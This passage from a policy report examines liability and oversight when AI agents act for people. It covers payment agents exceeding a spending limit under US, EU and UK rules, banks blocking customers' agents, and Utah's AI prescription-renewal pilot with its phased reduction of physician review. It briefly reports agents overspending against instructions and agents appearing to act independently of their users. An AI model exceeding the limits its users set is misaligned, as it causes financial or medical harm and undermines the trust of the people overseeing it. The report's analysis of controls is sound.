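Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests two ways around this. The agent could receive a token, limited in time and scope, showing that the customer has already authenticated, or it could present proof of authentication through a restricted connection without holding her password. Freshfields says no current rule explicitly provides for authentication started by something other than a human, so firms may need guidance from regulators. A token for "any airline, up to $600" looks especially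 doubtful, because neither the exact amount nor the payee was known when she authenticated.

The customer can also avoid fresh authentication by authenticating once, when she gives a travel company a mandate to collect the money itself later. The $940 payment might then go through. But if her authorisation didn't state the exact amount, and the payment was more than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a full refund. A mandate with a $600 ceiling would be strong evidence of what she expected. The travel company could still claim the price of the ticket from her under their contract.

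EU and UK rules put more of the burden of unauthorised payments on the bank than US rules do. The bank generally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day, and its record that somebody used her credentials doesn't by itself prove that she authorised the payment. If the bank didn't apply strong authentication when it should have, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. But if she gave the agent her password and let it approve requests on her phone, the bank will see a normal payment and may accuse her of gross negligence, which can make her liable for the full amount.

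In the EU and the UK, a company needs a licence to start payments from customers' accounts at other banks. If a licensed provider is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds her first and can then recover the loss from the provider. This is closer to what consumers would probably expect than the US result. This protection applies only if the agent's provider has a licence and connects through the official channel, and the $940 counts as unauthorised.

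Freshfields found no guidance on that last point. It suggests that UK regulators might follow the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a victim is tricked into sending money. The sending bank must usually reimburse the victim up to £85,000, and it splits the cost equally with the receiving bank. The comparison works for the fake airline but is weak for the real one, because an agent that misreads a fare hasn't defrauded anybody, and it's hard to see why the airline's bank should pay half.

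The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also requires firms, under its Consumer Duty, to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Freshfields asks whether this obliges banks to accept payments by agents if customers want them, but also says the duty could lead a bank to restrict agents where they expose customers to disproportionate risk. In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI, including more autonomous systems, could change retail finance. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* reports that the trade body UK Finance has told the FCA that AI intermediaries could come to make purchases and obtain financial products for consumers.

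In November 2025, the EU's Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that will replace much of the current directive. Until it applies, the existing rules determine who pays for the ticket.

### How a payment mandate with limits works

The technical remedy is to turn "no more than $600" into a limit that a system other than the agent can check. For the flight, it could work like this:

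1. **Identity.** The agent's provider registers with a card network and receives a cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with the key, so the airline can tell a registered agent from an unknown program.
2. **Mandate.** The customer approves the terms on her phone: one purchase, from an airline, at most $600 including taxes and fees, by Friday. Her phone signs them.
3. **Token.** The card issuer or network gives the agent a substitute card number that works only within those terms. The agent never gets the real number.
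4. **Check.** When the airline asks for $940, the system that controls the token compares the request with the terms and refuses it.
5. **Revocation.** If the customer changes her mind, the issuer cancels the token. Her ordinary card keeps working.

Without the words "including taxes and fees", an agent could buy a $590 fare and add $350 of baggage and seat charges, for a total of $940. The words "one purchase" rule out buying two one-way tickets at $470 each, which would also total $940.

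Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses signed mandates to record what a customer allowed. If she is present, she and the merchant both sign the basket with its price, so she would see the $940 before buying. If she is absent, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance that sets the conditions for the agent. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the issuer that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present.

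The protocol gives the parties evidence, but it doesn't stop a payment by itself. Somebody has to compare the $940 payment with the mandate and refuse it. In the data format Google released with the first version, the intent mandate had separate fields for merchants, item codes, refundability and an expiry time, but the maximum price went into a plain-language description. Software can't check a payment against a description as easily as against a number, because the description has to be interpreted, possibly by the kind of model that misread the fare. Anyone adopting the protocol should check that their version has a separate field for the price limit.

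According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa's rules require a company that lets users order through agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that let the $940 through would therefore probably have broken Visa's rules. The network could fine it, but the rules don't automatically return the $340 to the customer. Complying with the rules also doesn't protect a provider if she sues it for breach of contract.

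*The checkout page is gone*, from the newsletter Trusted Agents, reports that Mastercard has released an open-source system called Verifiable Intent, which builds on its own Agent Pay service and Google's protocol. The named partners include the payment companies Adyen, Fiserv, Worldpay and Checkout.com. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* says that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability "no longer hold" when agents act for users. This is a fair description of the problem, but it doesn't specify who will refund the customer.

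The same $600 limit gives very different protection depending on who enforces it:

| Where the limit is | Who enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to the agent | The model | It misreads the fare |
| The provider's software | The provider | The software has a bug, or the agent has another card number |
| A signed mandate sent to the airline | The airline or its payment processor | They don't check the mandate |
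| The payment token | The card issuer or network | The agent buys two cheaper tickets, unless the token works only once |
| A prepaid wallet holding $600 | The wallet provider | The agent buys a useless ticket for $590 |

Freshfields describes prepaid "AI wallets" as a way for agents to pay without approval of each transaction. They are crude but robust, because a misunderstanding can't lead the agent to spend more than the wallet holds. For a customer, a single-use token with a spending limit set at the card issuer is probably best, since it prevents overspending and keeps the dispute rights of a credit card.

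An agent can stay within all of these limits and still make a bad purchase. The Mondaq alert gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer could argue that the ticket had to be usable, even though the instructions didn't say so. A provider can reduce such disputes by asking the customer to confirm unusual terms, such as a short connection or a non-refundable fare, but each extra question makes the agent less convenient.

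*Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, warns that the industry is moving faster on accepting agents' payments than on verifying who the agents are. It compares this with early e-commerce, when online card payments spread before adequate fraud controls and the resulting fraud cost billions. Even perfect identification would show only which agent asked for $940, not whether the customer had allowed the payment.

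Revocation raises a legal problem as well as a technical one. If the customer cancels the agent's permission in her bank's app, she has notified the bank, and under Regulation E or Z she should not be liable for what the agent does next. If she cancels it only in the provider's app, the bank may never find out. The provider should pass the revocation on to the issuer immediately and tell the customer when the issuer has confirmed it.

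### Why US banks started blocking agents

A mandate helps only if the agent uses it. Many agents instead log in to the bank's website with the customer's own password.

In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, Mills (2026) wrote that major US banks had detected outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customers had willingly given the agents their logins, against the banks' rules. Some agents had phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a user had authorised an agent.

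The report relied on unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes that the reports don't establish any financial losses. If the banks often can't tell what a user asked for, they also can't be sure an agent went beyond it. The reports are good evidence that customers share their passwords with agents, but they only weakly support the claim that agents misuse them.

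The password is a problem even if no agent misbehaves. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that the bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using the customer's login from the customer. The agent has all her permissions and no separate audit trail, and the bank can't apply a $600 limit to the agent alone.

The launch of Meta's Muse, a personal assistant, seems to have prompted the banks to act. National Law Review lists the steps that four of them announced between 13 and 20 October 2026:

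| Institution | Action | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't let outside agents log in; from 1 January 2027, its terms treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own | Share balances and similar data, read-only |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money, 10 to 20 times a week | Use Schwab's own assistant |
| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions | Share some data, read-only |
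| Wells Fargo | Has no outright block; from 24 November 2026, its terms treat every payment by an agent as authorised | Use an agent at their own risk |

Read-only access lets an agent see an account without moving money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab is developing such a connection for outside agents and that Bank of America's chief executive wants a person involved whenever money leaves an account. Read-only access is a sensible default for budgeting, but it wouldn't have prevented the $940 purchase, because an agent with a card number can pay the airline without access to the bank account.

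### What the banks' new terms can and cannot do

PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported the bank's change on the day it took effect. Citi made a similar change to its agreement in November, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports similar changes at Citizens and PNC. TechRadar interprets the changes to mean that customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent. Customers who use Citi's own AI tools, however, take on no extra liability.

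The new terms change little for the $940 ticket, since a customer who gave away her debit card details would probably bear the loss under Regulation E anyway. They matter more for the hijacked agent and the fake airline, where a bank would rely on its contract to treat a thief's payment as "authorised", even though it might not be under the regulation.

A contract can't simply cancel the customer's rights. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, voids agreements that waive the protections it gives consumers. Under Regulation Z, a contract can lower the cardholder's liability but not raise it, and a lower limit in state law also applies (GovInfo, 2012). Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal law. If a bank rejects a claim only because its terms say so,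 the customer should ask how the payment meets the legal definition.

Merchants are also writing such terms. Black Enterprise reports that Target now treats purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer. Others refuse agents altogether. National Law Review reports that Delta has barred them, so the agent in the example might not have been able to buy a ticket there.

### The case for letting customers use agents

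Banks have a commercial reason, separate from security, to stop customers' agents from moving money. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%, and an agent could move idle money to them automatically. A customer with $20,000 in a checking account would earn $20 a year at 0.1% and $660 at 3.3%. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

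A TechRadar columnist opposes a full ban on agents, partly because it would let banks decide which services customers may use. This is a fair objection, since people have long let accountants and relatives handle their money. But a customer who authorises an agent to compare savings rates hasn't necessarily authorised it to transfer her savings, and if she shares her password, she can't limit the agent to comparing rates.

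Banks had a similar dispute with data services such as Plaid, which used to collect account data by logging in with customers' passwords. The CFPB's open banking rule of October 2024, under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, was meant to replace this with secure connections that let customers share their data for free. Banks sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed revision to the White House for review. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB is moving to lift the ban on data-access fees. The revision also raises the question of who counts as a consumer's representative, which could determine whether banks must deal with AI agents at all.

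National Law Review also reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Because the regulators are unnamed and their comments were private, banks should not treat the comments as official approval.

If banks stopped agents from logging in with customers' passwords and offered them no other way to pay, they would protect customers from their agents but also protect themselves from competition. A separate connection for agents, with its own login, a spending limit and an off switch, would deal with most of the security problem, so banks that say security is their only concern should be willing to build one.

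It is unclear how many customers want this. Mastercard reports that one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. In a survey in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay, although 50% of Americans said they had already used AI to help with a retail purchase. Demand for unattended payment may be low partly because customers are unsure about refunds. If so, clearer liability rules would increase demand.

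### What six banks propose

On 22 September 2026, a month before the Axios report, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by AI agents. Their paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, covers transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable for adoption, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* calls them a foundation for discussion and says a paper on how to apply them will follow.

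The most useful idea for the $940 ticket is that liability should depend on where risks and errors enter the transaction. If the model misread the fare, the agent's provider would pay. If the airline showed a price of $600 and then added $340, the airline would pay. If the card issuer ignored a limit on its own token, the issuer would pay. If the customer told the agent that $600 was only a rough figure, she would pay.

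This is fairer than the US result for a debit card, where it makes no difference whose error it was. It also gives each party a reason to fix its own part. However, somebody has to find out where the error entered, and investigating a $340 loss could easily cost more than the loss itself. A workable version would refund the customer first whenever a payment exceeds a clear, signed limit, then let the companies settle the rest among themselves. The EU and UK rules on licensed payment providers already work similarly.

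The principles also cover conflicts of interest. An agent might choose a worse ticket because its provider earns a higher commission from one airline or saves computing costs by searching less. The banks want agents to disclose sponsored choices and whose interests they serve. The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* mentions two further risks, that agents enter customers' card details directly into websites and that they steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent that paid for the ticket by bank transfer instead of credit card to save a fee, for example, would also give up the customer's dispute rights. The warning about payment methods is a good one, although banks have an interest in making it because they earn money from cards.

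### The dispute with the agent's provider

The customer's strongest claim over the $940 ticket may be against the provider, where the law is least settled. According to the alert on Mondaq, her position against a US bank is largely settled, but ordinary contract and agency law governs her dispute with the provider, case by case. If the provider promised to respect a $600 limit and its agent paid $940, it has probably broken that promise. If she uses the ticket, her loss would normally be $340, but if she flies without objecting, the provider may argue that she accepted the purchase.

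PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney went further, saying that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking at a conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by banks. This was one official's view, not a rule, but there are good reasons for it. The provider can test the agent, correct an error for all its customers at once and spread the losses across many customers' fees, while the customer can do little except stop using the agent.

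Providers can fairly object that customers may regret a purchase and then claim the agent exceeded its instructions. "Find me a cheap flight, ideally under $600" doesn't clearly forbid a $940 ticket if every other fare costs more. A sensible rule would make the provider pay when its agent breaks a limit stated as a number, a date or a named payee, and leave the customer with the risk of vague instructions. The provider could avoid most disputes by asking the customer to confirm the limit before the agent starts.

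That division depends on records. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) says the six banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before and after payment. For the flight, the following records would matter most:

| Record | What it could settle | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| The exact limit she approved, with the time | Whether $600 was a ceiling or a preference | A mandate signed on her phone |
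| The fare and conditions the airline offered | Whether the agent misread the price or the airline changed it | An offer signed by the airline |
| The payment request and the agent's identity | Whether this agent asked for $940 | The card network or issuer |
| The limits on the token at that moment | Whether the issuer should have refused | The issuer |
| Any revocation, with the time each party received it | Whether the agent still had permission | The bank and the provider |
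| Her complaint and any cancellation | Whether she accepted the ticket | Her messages and the airline's booking record |

The provider's conversation log is weaker evidence than the signed mandate, because the provider controls the log and has money at stake. The Mondaq alert warns that a checkbox isn't enough either, because the record has to establish what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. The signature would show that a screen saying "$600 maximum, including taxes and fees" was approved on her phone. If the screen said only "Allow this agent to shop for you", the signature would be just as valid, but it wouldn't help decide who should pay the $340.

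## Prescription renewals by AI

In a pilot in Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether to recommend renewing a patient's prescription. Under the plan, it will eventually send most renewals to the pharmacy without waiting for a doctor. Unlike a mistaken payment, which a bank can sometimes recall, a dose can't be taken back, so the most important checks are those made before the patient gets the drug.

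State law normally allows only licensed people to renew prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend enforcement of chosen state rules while a company tests a product. The state calls this regulatory mitigation. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot with Doctronic on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

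### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and has no refills left. The procedure for her request appears in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title:

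1. **Identity.** She opens a free account, and an outside company such as CLEAR or ID.me confirms who she is. This also stops her from collecting extra refills through several accounts. Before going further, Doctronic has to tell her that she is dealing with an AI system, how it will use her data and where she can complain.
2. **Earlier prescription.** She uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with her verified identity.
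3. **Prescription history.** Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions and of what pharmacies have dispensed. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the request goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. **Clinical questions.** The AI asks what she takes the drug for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
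5. **Decision.** The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. She can also ask for a physician at any point.
6. **Physician's review.** In the first phase, a Utah-licensed physician reviews the renewal before it goes out.
7. **Transmission.** Doctronic sends the renewal to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system.
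8. **Pharmacist's check.** The pharmacist can fill the prescription or refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug, such as an opioid, that federal law restricts because people may abuse it). After a limited number of refills, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

Only some of these steps work independently of the AI:

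| Check | Who or what performs it | Outside the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An outside identity company | Yes |
| Photo of the bottle | Doctronic's image software | No |
| Prescription history | Surescripts supplies the record, and Doctronic's system compares it | Partly |
| Clinical questions | The AI, relying on the patient's answers | No |
| Permitted drugs | A list in the agreement, applied by Doctronic's system | Partly |
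| Review before release | A physician working with Doctronic | Yes, but not outside the company |
| Dispensing | The patient's pharmacist | Yes |

The clinical questions are the weakest point. If the woman says her last kidney test was normal, no laboratory confirms it, whereas the gate described earlier would require a signed statement from the laboratory. The agreement also doesn't describe a technical lock that stops a renewal from being sent without a physician's approval. An assessor should ask for one and test it.

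The pharmacist is the only person outside Doctronic who sees the renewal before the patient takes the drug. The pharmacist can spot a conflict with another drug they have dispensed to her, and can see from the label that an AI system was involved. But the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to send the pharmacist her answers to the AI's questions, so the pharmacist can't check whether the AI missed something she told it.

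About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and described "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the Office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk of harm to typical users.

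### The three phases

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs on the original list, while other accounts give 190 or 191. The list includes the stool softener docusate, the blood thinner apixaban, antidepressants and birth control. It excludes injectables and controlled substances.

The physician's part shrinks as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
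|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the report's terms, phase one is close to mediated execution with a human gate. Phase two is logging with a full review, and phase three is logging with a review of a sample, apart from the checks that remain at the identity company and the pharmacy. A physician who finds a mistake in phase two can still phone the patient, perhaps before she collects the tablets. In phase three, nobody will look at nine out of ten renewals even if the company samples the full 10%.

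Press accounts of the thresholds differ from the signed agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much larger trial. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The agreement specifies 250 patients in total and a full review in phase two, but the Office's director can approve changes to the plan in writing. In April the state also said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, so reaching 250 patients is not enough.

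The pilot was still in phase one, according to the latest reports. Fierce Healthcare reported this seven months after the launch, and in October 2026 Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal. Headlines about AI renewing prescriptions "without a doctor" therefore describe what the agreement would allow later.

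The 12-month agreement ended on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension allowed, of up to 12 more months. Anyone citing the pilot as a precedent would need to check whether it did. In its guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to report publicly which phase a pilot is in and when it changed phases.

### The first five months

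In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report its percentages, but neither gives the number of cases, which Fierce calls a small sample. Per 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Requests | The AI's decision | The reviewing physician's opinion |
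|---|---|---|
| 655 | Renew | Renewal was appropriate |
| 65 | Renew | More information needed, such as a laboratory result |
| 193 | Escalate | Escalation was appropriate |
| 87 | Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations.

Some accounts give 97% agreement instead of 91%. Both figures concern the renewals that the AI recommended. The first physician approved 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate based on what the AI had gathered. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

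The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second opinion could only raise it. No second physician reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first had approved, though one might have objected to some of them. The 91% figure is therefore more useful for deciding whether the AI can act alone. If phase three had already applied, the 65 renewals in the second row would have gone to pharmacies, and physicians would later have reviewed six or seven of them at a 10% sampling rate.

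Neither figure measures harm. A request for another blood test may be overly cautious, and the state says the disagreements reported in the first months carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But the physicians judged the file the AI had put together. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the file would look complete and the physician would probably approve the renewal. Automation bias, discussed earlier, makes such an approval more likely.

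The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The company needs good agreement rates to reach the phases in which it can spend less on physicians. That incentive may or may not have affected the reviewers' judgment. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state has started an independent review. It appears to have produced no findings yet, since in October Origo still described the results as based on reports from the participating physicians.

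A better test would give the same requests, along with some planted cases that should fail, to outside physicians who can't see the AI's recommendation. It would also need a comparison group of ordinary renewals, because physicians disagree with each other too. Without that group, nobody can tell whether 91% agreement is better or worse than the agreement between two physicians.

### What 250 reviewed cases can prove

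Even if physicians had found no errors at all in phase one, a perfect record over 250 cases would leave room for a fairly high error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the trial lengths suggested in earlier sections are also based on it. For 250 cases the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 errors. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that.

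| Error-free cases | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Errors possible in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The second row corresponds to phases one and two together, with one renewal per patient. The limit also holds only if the reviewing physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, 250 cases with no noticed errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4%.

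The rule of three doesn't apply directly to the pilot's record, which includes objections, but the same method works with a different calculation. These accounts omit the number of cases, so suppose the data sheet covered 250 requests. The AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and in about five of them neither physician would have been satisfied. That is a rate of 2.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is just under 6%, or nearly 6,000 in 100,000 renewals. If we count every case in which the first physician wanted more information, about 16 in 180, the limit is roughly 13%. Both limits would be higher with fewer cases.

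These are limits on disagreement, and most of the disputed renewals would probably have caused no harm. But the limits show how much depends on the definition of an error. Before phase two begins, the state should say which disagreements count as errors and how many it will accept.

The average error rate can also hide a high error rate for a particular drug. The list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and blood thinners. If 250 patients were divided evenly among nine classes, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors in a class would still leave a possible error rate of up to about 10%. Some of the roughly 190 drugs would probably not come up. The version of the rule in Becker's Hospital Review, which requires 250 prescriptions per class, would therefore be better than the one in the agreement. If no errors were found, it would lower that limit to 1.2% for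 every class, including blood thinners.

Changing the system also weakens the earlier evidence. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have called some escalations overly cautious. That might help patients, but the 91% applies to the system before the change. A version that approves more renewals should have its own set of reviewed cases. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns, in TechTarget's account, that vendors may change a tool significantly after its approval without the same scrutiny.

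Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. More importantly, choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a drug someone has taken for years no longer suits them.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

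On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment, they wrote, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

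The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a licensed physician reviews every renewal in phase one, that medical professionals vetted the plan before launch and led the state to add safeguards, and that the AI's questions must cover the points the Board listed. The Office gets monthly reports and can cancel the pilot at any time.

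This is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension. A patient whose renewal a physician has approved is arguably no worse off than one whose doctor clears a queue of refill requests at the end of the day. But the answer depends on physician approval, a safeguard that the pilot is designed to remove. The Board mainly objects to renewals that no practitioner assesses first, and a good record in phase one could settle that objection only if the physicians were able to notice what the AI had missed.

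The state has since set up a joint working group with the Board, according to Fierce Healthcare. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, also urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Mello also points out that doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a visit, where they may offer a vaccine or find an unrelated illness. Even an accurate renewal system would remove that opportunity. The agreement preserves some of it by requiring a visit after a limited number of refills.

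### The dispute over the health record

The AI does not normally see the patient's full medical record, and apparently neither does the reviewing physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether the state should make access to the full record a condition of renewal.

Surescripts can confirm that the woman's pharmacy dispensed lisinopril in March. Her doctor's electronic health record may show a kidney test from April, falling blood pressure, a pregnancy, or a note telling her to stop the drug. She may leave them out because she has forgotten them or doesn't know they matter. The memorandum acknowledges that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

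Its defence is that many renewals already happen without the record. Emergency doctors often rely on Surescripts or on what patients tell them. Online clinics renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and covering doctors approve refill requests with little review of each one. When a pharmacist can't reach the prescriber, Utah also lets them dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

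The comparison with the pharmacist is of limited help because an emergency refill is meant to last only until the patient reaches her doctor, whereas Doctronic offers up to 90 days at a time and may renew again. The memorandum also acknowledges that emergency doctors can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may know her.

The Office considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew only if it retrieves the record from another provider, or if the patient accepts a free video appointment with a clinician on her first or second visit.
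- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these, but a patient who declines both can still get her renewal. Doctronic records her reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The Office recommends Option B because it worries that Option A would exclude the people the pilot is meant to help. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But those adults could still take the free appointment, so Option A would exclude only people who have no accessible record and refuse to speak to a clinician. That group may be fairly small, although the memorandum gives no estimate of its size.

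The Office also argues that the record would add little safety because physicians review everything in phase one and the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The first reason will no longer apply in phase two. The second is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which proposes laboratory conditions for four drugs on the list and mentions that kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list.

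Those proposals are better than the general recommendation:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Questions about bleeding before each refill; a first fill of 30 days; a physician visit at about day 90 and twice-yearly physician reviews; current laboratory values on file before release |
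| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

Someone other than the patient or the AI can confirm a laboratory value that is "on file". The state could extend this approach by requiring the record, or a visit with a clinician, for every drug whose safety depends on test results, and applying Option B to the rest. A patient renewing an antihistamine, for example, doesn't need to hand over her medical history. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

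A control that refuses too many renewals can also harm patients, because someone who waits weeks for an appointment may run out of tablets. The memorandum cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Doctronic's chief executive attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, but that share includes patients who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. After three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

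### Liability and the name on the prescription

The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, but Doctronic's posted terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review reports a price of $4 per renewal, so a patient who renews every month would pay $24 in six months and her cap would be $200. The memorandum proposes deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI.

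The state has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In phase three, a pharmacist may therefore see the name of a physician who has never looked at the case. The label saying that the renewal came from an AI system helps, but it would be clearer if it also said whether a physician had reviewed the renewal.

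### How federal rules handle controlled drugs

For controlled drugs, federal rules require the named prescriber to sign. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets out the procedure for electronic prescriptions in Part 1311 of its regulations:

- Before prescribers get signing credentials, an approved outside body or their own hospital has to verify their identity. Two people must act to give a prescriber signing rights in the software.
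- An assistant may fill in the prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it. The software displays the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions, and the prescriber signs with two of three elements: a password, a fingerprint or similar feature, and a separate device.
- If anyone changes those details after the prescriber has marked the prescription as ready, the prescriber has to review it again. A change to its content on the way to the pharmacy makes it invalid.
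- Prescribers may not let anyone else use their password or device.
- Every month, the software gives each prescriber a log of the controlled drugs prescribed in his or her name.

Most of these controls are forms of ones described elsewhere in this report. The signing step is dual control when an assistant prepares the prescription, the rule on changes ties the approval to one exact action, and the monthly log gives prescribers a record to reconcile. An AI system could prepare a prescription for a controlled drug under these rules, but a physician who gave it the password and device would break the rules. Utah can't waive federal rules, so it could not have let Doctronic's AI authorise controlled drugs by itself.

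Utah could easily apply two of the rules to ordinary drugs. In phase one, Doctronic's software could hold each renewal until the physician had signed the exact prescription on the screen. In later phases, every named prescriber could get a monthly log and report any renewal that looked wrong. Neither rule would guarantee careful review, since a physician can sign 50 prescriptions in a row without thinking, much as doctors override most drug alerts. But a signature would at least show who released each prescription.

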